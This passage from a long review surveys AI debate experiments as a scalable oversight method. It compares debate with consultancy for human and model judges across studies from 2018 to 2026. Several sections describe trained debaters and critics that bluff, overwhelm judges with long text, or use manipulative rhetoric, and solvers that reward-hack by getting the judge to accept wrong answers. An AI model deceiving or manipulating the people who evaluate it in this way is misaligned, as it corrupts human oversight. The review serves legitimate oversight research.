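In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob, the critic, doesn't need to be honest. After training, developers would use only Alice's first answer, not Bob's critiques or Alice's rebuttals. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible regardless of the facts. If Bob is more successful at exposing real errors than imaginary ones, training still rewards Alice for being right.

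That argument holds only while it is harder to convince the judge of false errors than of real ones, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that Bob's tactics don't inspire confidence. It also differs from the 2018 hope that honesty would be the best strategy for both debaters, because only the solver has to become honest.

A further experiment tested whether Bob could learn to be a reliable critic. The researchers froze Alice's weights and rewarded Bob using the correct answers. Bob learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether Alice was right, but improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. Bob could therefore often recognise an error without being able to convince the judge of it, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or because the judge rarely changed its verdict. A better critic alone might not bring debate up to the level of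 the answer checker.

Debate may also look more effective in mathematics than it would elsewhere, because each problem has a definite answer and a clear error is hard to defend. The researchers expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones on questions of value or taste. But the task was unusually hard for the judge in one respect, because the verdict depended only on the final answer, and a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right number. A judge who knows a step is wrong must then solve the problem alone, which reduces the benefit of having a critic find the flaw.

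### Why judge hacking grew in one study and fell in the other

The MATS researchers saw judge hacking increase during debate training, while Google DeepMind reports that debate reduces it. The findings differ partly because the two groups made different comparisons. Google DeepMind compared debate with training without a critic, where the judge deteriorated quickly. The MATS researchers highlighted how the judge changed between the start and end of debate training. A judge can get worse during debate training and still do better than it would have without a critic.

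The hacking also came from different players. Google DeepMind's baseline failed because Alice, the solver, got the judge to accept wrong answers, whereas the MATS debates failed because the critic got correct answers rejected. Adding a critic protects the judge from the solver but lets the critic mislead it, so the net effect depends on how much freedom the critic has.

Word limits are probably the most important difference between the two teams' experiments. The MATS critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, several times as much as Bob, and learned to overwhelm the judge. Google DeepMind's critic did much the same until the researchers restricted it, before running their main experiment.

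Kenton and colleagues also emphasise a difference in how hard the problems were for the model. The model in the MATS study could already solve most of its problems before training, so the researchers had to weaken it by limiting how much it could write. In the runs where Qwen filled both roles, the judge also needed little help at the start. Google DeepMind chose harder problems, and its model still had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions. This difference could matter because a critic has to rely more on false accusations to win when there are fewer real errors to find.

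The judges also differed. Google DeepMind's standard judge could reason at length and check Bob's claims, whereas the MATS study's Llama 3.1 8B was swayed by strong language. The stronger judge in the MATS study also started rejecting correct solutions, but more slowly. In Google DeepMind's study, weakening the judge made Bob bluff more. The critic spoke last in both main experiments, so speaking order doesn't explain the difference in results, though speaking last may have made hacking easier in each. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

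### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment and Google DeepMind also disagree about whether the critic has to learn. Arcadia found an ordinary critic about as useful as an optimised one. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that stayed fixed during training did no better than no critic at all, and they concluded that the critic, Bob, must train alongside Alice.

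The amount of optimisation may explain this. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions does little to exploit a critic's weaknesses, and the Arcadia researchers suggest that a stronger critic might become useful only once the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary one. Over a long training run, Alice can learn which errors an unchanging critic misses, just as Alice learned to fool the judge.

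*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a small study from August 2026, applied the same idea to the judge. It returned to the pixel game of 2018, with a judge who sees only 4 of an image's 36 squares. Unlike the original, it compared debate with a single consultant who chooses all four squares. The researchers also varied how hard the players tried to win, from choosing squares at random to choosing the best possible ones.

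When the judge was trained only on random squares and then kept fixed, stronger consultants chose the wrong image label more often. Their accuracy fell by 3.1% to 22.8% across the six sets of images, while debaters' accuracy hardly changed. The opponent protected the judge from manipulation but did not help it learn much more about the image, since debate was never more than 2.9% better than a consultant who did not try to choose persuasive squares.

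The advantage disappeared when the judge was trained on the evidence that players chose. On handwritten digits, a judge trained this way was right 95.8% of the time with a consultant. With a critic that tried only to lower the judge's confidence, a trained judge was right 92.3% of the time when each player revealed two squares in one turn, and 85.2% when they alternated single squares.

Training the judge also produced the improvement in Anthropic's 2023 experiment. It may be a better defence against hacking than a word limit, because debaters would have to exploit a judge that keeps changing. But both experiments trained the judge on correct answers, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Developers would have to train the judge on questions they can check and hope that its skill carries over to harder ones.

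## Human judges with prior beliefs and biases, 2025–2026

In most earlier experiments, human judges had no reason to favour either answer before the debate began. They were unlikely to have firm views on, for example, why a fictional Russian agent sells guns. Someone who supervises an AI system's work on medicine or public policy may already have an opinion, and Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that judges would reject true premises because of what they already believed. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 investigated this concern and related ones, mostly with people who had no training in debate.

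### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work.

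Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. The judge then had three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, who argued for the right answer about half the time. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and judges could ask questions. The researchers supplied both reliable sources and misinformation, so the dishonest side also had published material to cite.

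| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Each protocol had 448 sessions. Debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy in final accuracy was statistically significant overall and among mainstream judges, but not among sceptics (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy misled mainstream judges and slightly helped sceptics, though a test for a difference between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

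The session counts show that judges were right 84% of the time with an honest consultant and 37% with a dishonest one. Of the judges who started with the right answer and had a consultant argue against it, only 49% kept it. At these rates, judges would be as accurate with consultancy as with debate if consultants were right on about 70% of claims.

Debate also improved calibration, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy. As at NYU, judges in consultancy ended up with worse scores than if they had always answered 50%.

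The main weakness is how Rahman and colleagues chose the debate judges. All 68 people did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments. They didn't start out much more accurate, so they probably knew no more about COVID-19. Still, selection and practice could explain part of the 10 points.

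The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the claims while playing the human participants, using their demographic details and beliefs. With these personas, it was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, compared with 69.8% without a persona. Rahman and colleagues suggest that such judges could help supervise advanced models. But GPT-4o's verdicts with personas matched the participants' verdicts in debate only 66% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%.

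Only model judges saw the study's 184 claims about climate change, so this part of the study provides no evidence about people with strong views on climate. Dishonest consultants sharply lowered the judges' accuracy, while debate gave steadier results. About four-fifths of the claims were true, so a judge that called every claim true would have scored about 80%.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

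People know that the AI systems they use are usually right, and that knowledge may bias them. Gabriel Recchia of Modulo Research and colleagues studied this problem in *Confirmation bias*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026.

In their main experiment, which didn't involve debate, they hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their checking.

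Participants who had the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so people who spent roughly 16 hours on research did no better than if they had accepted every one of its answers.

Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Many treated a failure to find contradictory evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong, so the research was of some use. But experts thought only 39% of the guiding questions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

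In a preliminary experiment with a simple form of debate, 192 people each answered four questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, and half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers. Participants were right 73% of the time with the arguments and 69% without them, while the model alone scored 75%. With about 384 answers in each group, the four-point difference could easily be chance. The result also applies only to a single exchange of arguments.

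Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chat assistant scored higher than either did alone. On the exam questions, conversations that led to right answers averaged 4.5 turns, against 5.6 for wrong ones, and people did best when they didn't chat at all. Perhaps participants answered for themselves when they knew the subject and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy can outscore both the person and the model without anyone detecting an error, but it stops working once the model knows more than the person about everything. The evidence is suggestive, because hard questions would also produce longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern didn't appear on the QuALITY questions, where participants had no prior knowledge.

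The paper recommends open consultancy as a baseline. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges in which any oversight method beat open consultancy when the consultant was a frontier model. The comparison by Rahman and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because they assigned the consultant a side.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

María Victoria Carro and colleagues had earlier tested whether models argue better for what they believe. Their October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, examined the judges' beliefs. It used ten scientific developments that many people know little about, including exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. For each development, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each pair with one true and one false, but experts didn't check them.

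For one topic, participants first said whether they thought supersonic aircraft existed, then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will tend to choose the false statement. Across the study, participants' specific choices matched their general beliefs 67% of the time.

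Participants then read a finished debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned one copy acting as a consultant. Each debater wrote three speeches of up to 100 words. The debaters' only advantage over participants was their greater knowledge, since they had no hidden text to draw on. The researchers required each debater to stick to the general belief behind its statement, to keep the two sides from drifting towards the same position.

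| Condition | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

(The study reports 507 participants, but these groups add up to 493.)

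The main result is that debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. It helped most when judges' general belief was wrong, raising their accuracy from 20% to 44%, compared with 62% to 70% for judges whose belief was true. In consultancy, judges' average confidence rose by 16 points while their accuracy fell slightly.

### How much of the gain came from debate

The main result depends on a small number of judges. Of the 92 debate judges, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. This imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In consultancy, 16 judges switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one.

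A significant gain in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges, but their figures allow a rough one. Debate judges' final scores were about 9 points higher, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Comparing the changes in scores instead gives debate a 19-point advantage, with a margin of about 17. That difference is barely significant, and about 10 points of it come from debate judges' lower starting scores.

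The debate group began with 38 right answers out of 92, fewer than the half expected from random choice. This could be bad luck, and it left the group with more errors to correct. About 35% of the judges who began wrong switched to the right answer, and 11% of those who began right switched to the wrong one. At those rates, a group starting at 50% would have gained about 12 points instead of 16. If the group would have finished at 57.6% wherever it started, the gain from 50% would be under 8 points. The low start therefore accounts for somewhere between a quarter and a half of the 16-point gain.

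Members of the two discussion groups also read a debate and answered alone before talking to anyone, so adding them to the main group gives a steadier estimate. Accuracy among these 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is smaller than the headline gain but more secure, because it starts close to 50% and comes from over three times as many people. The pooled group also finished about ten points above the consultancy judges, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Debate probably helped these judges. The results of Rahman and colleagues make it plausible that debate helped more than consultancy, but this study doesn't establish that.

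The study also suggests that the benefit carries over to related questions. Judges who read about one subtopic and answered a question on another scored 58.4%, but the 95% interval, 49% to 67%, includes the score expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues point out that 58.4% is almost the same as the score in ordinary debate, but with groups this small, the comparison could have missed a difference of 13 points or more.

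### Why model judges gained so little

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges:

| Judge | Right before | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

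Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were significant. "Weaker" in the paper's title means weaker than the debaters, and nearly all of these models were more accurate than the human judges, even after the debate. The models had probably learned many of the facts in training. The top five had little room to improve, whereas the human judges started at or below 50% accuracy.

The small open models instead favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 68% and 27%. A judge this sensitive to order is hardly weighing the arguments, and its average accuracy over both orders will be near 50%.

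To create room for improvement, Carro and colleagues told models to hold either the true or the false general belief. This lowered the larger models' average starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, both significant, and barely changed the others. The researchers also told models to revise their view if the debate gave strong reasons, but they acknowledge that a model that kept its false belief may have been playing its assigned role rather than failing to follow the argument.

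In the experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate did no better than consultancy. Together, the results give good reason to doubt that a model judge will respond to debate as a person does. They are weaker evidence that debate can't help model judges, because so many of the models could already answer correctly.

### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

A judge with no opinion about a question can still be swayed by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this at Brown University with debates about four detective stories. In one story, a necklace disappears at a party. The culprit is a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel whose suit has large pockets. Judges saw only the debate, in which one side accused the culprit and the other the innocent suspect.

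The researchers generated one plain debate per story. They then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which keeps tying later points back to the facts in the opening speech
- verbosity
- logical fallacies
- professional-sounding jargon

Applying each technique to each side in two versions produced 64 manipulated debates. Each of 369 participants judged one debate, manipulated or plain.

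On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was significant alone. Each technique had only about 75 judges, so the study can't show which of them worked. The verbose speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges may have responded partly to content.

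The average hides a large imbalance between the speakers:

| Debate | People | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker manipulates | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker manipulates | 149 | 49.7% |

Compared with the plain debates, the first speaker did 4 points worse with manipulation and the second speaker did 21 points better, an average gain of 8.6. The first speaker may have had less to gain, or the 72 people who read plain debates may have favoured the first speaker by chance. The 17-point difference between the last two rows is stronger evidence because those groups are larger.

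Liu and colleagues screened the debates before showing them to people. Six language models judged each debate, and the researchers regenerated it unless at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates chosen because they had swayed at least one model. Without screening, the same techniques might have a smaller effect, though training might produce a larger one.

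The researchers also left the opponent's speeches as they were in the plain debate. This kept the comparison controlled, but it meant that the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or complained about jargon. The experiment therefore shows only how judges react to tricks that go unchallenged.

Few judges noticed the techniques on their own. About 55% reported biased argument in the manipulated debates, compared with 49% in the debates without manipulation. Only 30% identified the side using a technique. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, so a warning from an opponent might help.

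Judges were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but the order was the same in every version of a story. The true accusation came first in two stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder. With only four stories, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The title's claim that debate "is compromised" goes further than the evidence. The study shows that style can still sway people who are judging a debate, but it doesn't show that debate leaves judges worse off than other forms of help, because there was no consultant and nobody judged without a debate. Judges were right about 51% of the time with or without the techniques, because the researchers gave them equally to honest and dishonest debaters. The techniques would threaten accuracy if dishonest debaters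 used them more often or more effectively, which the experiment didn't test.

### Juries as a defence against shared errors

A bias that judges share is more dangerous than random error because a debater can learn to exploit it, as the trained debaters described earlier did. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata discuss this problem in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, they argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a jury of diverse judges might reduce the risk. They also stress the worst case, since a judge who is rarely wrong is still unsafe if a debater can steer the argument to a claim that the judge gets wrong.

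An invented example shows why diversity among judges matters. Suppose a debate can end on any of 100 claims, and a judge always gets the same ten wrong. The judge looks 90% accurate, but a dishonest debater who can choose the final claim will pick one of the ten. If three judges vote, each with ten blind spots scattered independently of the others', the majority is wrong only where at least two judges share a blind spot. That is about three claims in 100, which a determined debater could still find. With seven judges, it is about three in 1,000. If all the judges have the same blind spots, adding more of them changes nothing.

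Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. For human voting, they formed 72 groups of three after the experiment, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant.

Majority voting can explain these results without any special jury effect. Individual judges were right 58.6% of the time after a debate, and a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time. Voting raises accuracy when individual judges are right more than half the time and lowers it when they are right less than half the time, which also helps to explain why the groups started so low. The advantage of weighting by confidence is a difference of two groups out of 72.

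Weighting also works only if confident judges are right more often. In this study, people with at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. In the detective debates, however, judges who chose either of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

Voting was least accurate when judges shared an error. When most members of a human group held the false general belief, the majority was right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% after it. A vote can even be less accurate than a single judge. In one of the detective stories used by Liu and colleagues, only 29% of judges identified the culprit, and a majority of three such judges would be right only about 20% of the time.

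Model juries showed the same weakness. In one experiment, researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed two of them to hold the false belief. The majority was right 12% of the time both before and after the debate. Across all conditions, panels of seven were not reliably better than panels of three.

Discussion after the debate had little effect on people's accuracy. When groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose by five points. When one person talked with two models that held opposite beliefs, human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this increase could be due to chance.

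Among copies of one model, discussion led to conformity. In three-judge panels, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Minority judges with the right answer changed it somewhat more often than those with the wrong one. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the difference wasn't significant, and the judges were following assigned beliefs rather than competing to expose each other's errors.

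The best evidence for diversity comes from panels of seven judges drawn from five models and given varied demographic personas. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), while the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of Claude fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. This supports the proposal by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, but the researchers varied models and personas together, so they can't tell which helped. They also didn't test voting in diverse panels, which is the arrangement closest to the invented example.

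The debaters in these experiments argued for fixed statements and knew nothing about who would judge them, so none of these juries faced the kind of opponent the theory assumes. A harder test would let dishonest debaters practise against a jury and choose which claims to contest, to see whether they can find errors that most jurors share.

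## Why the experiments reached different results

The table lists the main experiments. Results are judges' accuracy unless the last column gives another measure.

| Institution or authors, year | Debaters | Judges | Task | Hidden from judge | Compared with | Result with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Search programs | Image classifier | Handwritten digits | All but six pixels | Six random pixels | 88.9%, against 59.4% |
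| OpenAI, 2019–20 | People | People | Physics problems | Nothing | No measured baseline | Judges unreliable; no published accuracy |
| NYU, 2022 | Freelance writers | Online workers, freelancers | QuALITY | Nothing, but little time to read | Story with quotations | No detectable gain |
| NYU, 2023 | People | People | QuALITY | Story | Consultancy | 84%, against 74% |
| NYU, 2023 | GPT-4 | People | QuALITY | Story | Consultancy | 78%, against 80% |
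| University College London, Anthropic and partners, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | People | QuALITY | Story | Consultancy; no help | 88%, against 78% and 60% |
| University College London, Anthropic and partners, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | QuALITY | Story | Consultancy; no help | 76%, against 54% and 48% |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Four models | Nine tasks | Text, in three tasks | Consultancy; no help | Usually better than consultancy; better than no help mainly with hidden text |
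| NYU, 2024 | Llama 3 8B, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | QuALITY | Story | Consultancy | 77%, against 68% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | People | COVID-19 claims | Debaters' sources | Consultancy | 70%, against 60% |
| Palaestra Research, 2026 | Five models | Weaker models | Code and logic | Nothing | Open consultancy | Macro-F1 up 14 to 16 points in three pairings, flat in two |
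| University of Buenos Aires and partners, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | People | Unfamiliar science | Nothing | Judges' first answers | 58%, against 41% |
| University of Buenos Aires and partners, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Eight models | Unfamiliar science | Nothing | Judges' first answers | One significant gain, one significant loss |
| MATS, 2026 | Qwen3-30B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | Nothing | Training with open consultancy | Solver more accurate, but judge got worse during training |
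| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trained | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Mathematics | Nothing | Training without a critic | Solver's peak accuracy 74.7%, against 72.6% |

Percentages from different rows aren't comparable. Judges scored 88% with GPT-4-Turbo debaters in the 2024 row and 84% with NYU's human debaters, but the two studies used different questions and different judges, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4-Turbo argued better. Human judges' unaided accuracy also varied, from 41% to 63% where it is known. The last two rows give the trained solver's accuracy rather than the judge's.

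### Beating consultancy and beating no help

Debate has outperformed consultancy more consistently than it has outperformed giving the judge no help. It has beaten consultancy for most judges and tasks, provided that the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, a condition that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes in its summary of the NYU, University College London and Google DeepMind studies. Debate has done less well against open consultancy. It won in three of Palaestra's five pairings, and in Google DeepMind's 2024 study, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate when the text was hidden.

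Judges who can't see the text do better with debate than with no help fairly consistently. When judges could see everything in the 2024 Google DeepMind study, only one of the four clearly gained from debate on text questions, and two did worse. In the COVID-19 and unfamiliar-science experiments, people improved on their first answers after debate. The consultancy groups in those studies also answered twice and didn't improve, so a second attempt alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

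When a judge is more accurate with debate than with consultancy, debate may only have reduced its accuracy by less. On tasks where no information was hidden from the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but most accurate with neither. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% with consultancy and from 85% to 79% with debate.

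### Hidden information

Google DeepMind's 2024 study is the best test of whether hidden text explains the difference, because the same model debated in the same format before the same judges on tasks with and without hidden text. Three of the four judges did better with debate than with no help on the hidden-text tasks, compared with one of the four on the other tasks. Part of this gap arises because judges with no help score lower when they can't see the text, so debate has a lower score to beat.

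The tasks also differ in subject and difficulty. The graduate-level science questions come closest to a controlled comparison, because debaters see an expert's explanation in one version and not in the other. However, the explanation may also give debaters information they lack, and Kenton and colleagues' significance tests pool tasks by type rather than comparing these two versions alone.

Debate can help even when no text is hidden from the judge, as it did for Palaestra's code and logic judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5 successfully judged GPT-4-level debaters on knowledge questions. Hiding the text doesn't guarantee a benefit either. The judges in NYU's 2023 experiment couldn't see the story, but GPT-4 debates gave them no advantage over GPT-4 consultancy.

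### The choice of baseline

The 2024 NYU study compared debate with three forms of consultancy, using one judge and one set of questions:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, scored separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Averaging helps because it cancels a judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking. Suppose a judge gives answer A an 80% chance after hearing A's consultant, and answer B a 70% chance after hearing B's, which leaves A with 30%. With one consultant, this judge always sides with the speaker and is right half the time. Averaging the two estimates gives A a 55% chance, so the judge picks A, the answer with the stronger case.

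Debate's advantage is 9 or 2 points, depending on the baseline. Even the 2-point advantage may not come from debaters' replies to each other. Arnesen and colleagues trained the consultants without an opponent, which may have made the consultants' arguments worse.

A credulous judge makes ordinary consultancy look even worse. Arnesen and colleagues note that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. If 50 of 100 consultants argue for the wrong answer and the judge agrees with 90 of the 100, it can be right at most 60 times, by agreeing with all 50 honest consultants and rejecting 10 dishonest ones, however good the honest consultants' arguments are. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that consultants could exploit this judge far too easily.

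However, hearing a second adviser doesn't always bring most of the benefit. In one of Palaestra's programming pairings, a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14 points, while a second consultant raised it by 2, which could be due to chance. That consultant wasn't assigned to oppose the first, so the test isn't quite the same as NYU's. The baseline also can't explain the 2023 NYU results, where debate scored 10 points higher than ordinary consultancy with human advocates and 2 points lower with GPT-4.

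### Debater skill

Differences in skill could explain that reversal, but people and GPT-4 differ in many other ways. Arnesen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing one debater at earlier and later stages of training while keeping the judge fixed. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained version.

More persuasive debaters don't always make judges more accurate. In Google DeepMind's 2024 study, choosing the best of four speeches appeared to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating as a debater, but it didn't significantly raise judges' accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues also consider the trend in Khan's data ambiguous among debaters at GPT-4's level.

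A debater's skill relative to the judge may matter more than its skill alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes how Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but success in every game fell as the supervised system became stronger. This is consistent with the NYU result, which covers a small improvement in a weak debater, but it suggests that the NYU trend may not continue indefinitely.

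When the judge can see the whole problem, a critic's skill at marking solutions may matter more than its skill at arguing. In Palaestra's three successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, in effect adopting its ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two pairings, the critic had no advantage in marking solutions.

### Length and interaction

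Controlled tests give little support to the NYU group's view that longer debates and questions from the judge partly explain its better result in 2023. Khan's human judges were right 88% of the time whether they read a finished debate or commented between rounds. In Palaestra's successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems.

Extra rounds of debate helped in Google DeepMind's 2026 training study only when the researchers had weakened the judge. The effect also depends on the task. Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Its debaters had no private space to reason, so a critic would often list several supposed flaws and withdraw them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

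All these tests used model debaters, which may not make good use of an extra round. NYU's judges rated people much better than GPT-4 at answering an opponent. Length could still matter for practised human debaters, since none of these experiments varied how long their debates were.

### Judges and what they already believe

People and models can respond differently to the same debates. In the unfamiliar-science experiment, people gained and most models didn't, but most of the models already knew many of the answers. Instructing a model to start with a true or false belief makes the comparison fairer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then responded in opposite ways when they began with the false belief:

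| Judge, starting belief and protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, true belief, debate | 91% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, false belief, debate | 13% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, true belief, consultancy | 92% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, false belief, consultancy | 11% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, false belief, debate | 4% | 20% |

Claude's average hardly changed in either protocol, but debate tended to confirm whatever belief Claude started with, while consultancy weakened it. A judge that hears two sides can choose the one it already favours. Gemini's result shows that this doesn't always happen, although both models were playing assigned roles.

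In Khan's experiment, the type of judge also affected debate's advantage over consultancy, but not its advantage over no help. Debate beat no help by 28 points with both human judges and GPT-4-Turbo. It beat consultancy by 10 points with human judges and 22 with GPT-4-Turbo. The human and model judges didn't get identical questions, but the model's tendency to accept consultants' arguments explains much of the difference.

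Human judges outscored the model judge in Khan's study, but GPT-4o judges with assigned personas outscored human judges in the COVID-19 study. GPT-4o may have started with more information about the claims than they did.

Another version of this explanation is that a judge needs a minimum level of ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics only for judges above a capability threshold. Their transcripts suggest why. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge checked the work in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but in only 31% after debate. However, Google DeepMind's weakened judge gained more from a rebuttal than the standard judge did. The threshold may therefore depend more on whether a judge checks what the debaters tell it than on whether it can solve the problem.

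### Training pressure

Most experiments before 2026 measured judges' accuracy with debaters that had not been trained to win. Kenton and colleagues argue from their 2026 study that the main benefit of debate appears during training. With the same starting model and the same judge, the judge got worse much faster without a critic. A test done before training could not have shown this difference.

Training doesn't fully explain the different results. In the MATS project, the judge got worse while training with a critic. Training also can't explain why the two earlier NYU experiments differed, or why Khan and Google DeepMind reached different results in 2024, because none of those main comparisons used debaters trained by reinforcement learning.

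A judge's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how useful its reward will be in training. Palaestra found that one critique from an untrained critic gave some judges nearly all the benefit of debate. Yet in Google DeepMind's preliminary training runs, critics that were not updated did no better than no critic. A critic might catch 95 of 100 wrong solutions but miss five that share a trick. The judge would look very accurate at first, but training would reward the trick until most wrong solutions used it.

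A judge can make many errors and still provide a useful reward if those errors don't favour wrong solutions. Google DeepMind's weakened judge was less accurate than the standard judge, even with both a critique and a rebuttal. But its verdicts worsened at about the same rate as the standard judge's did in ordinary debate, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it did with the standard judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how accurate it is at the start, though a less accurate judge also slows learning.

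### Which explanations have controlled support

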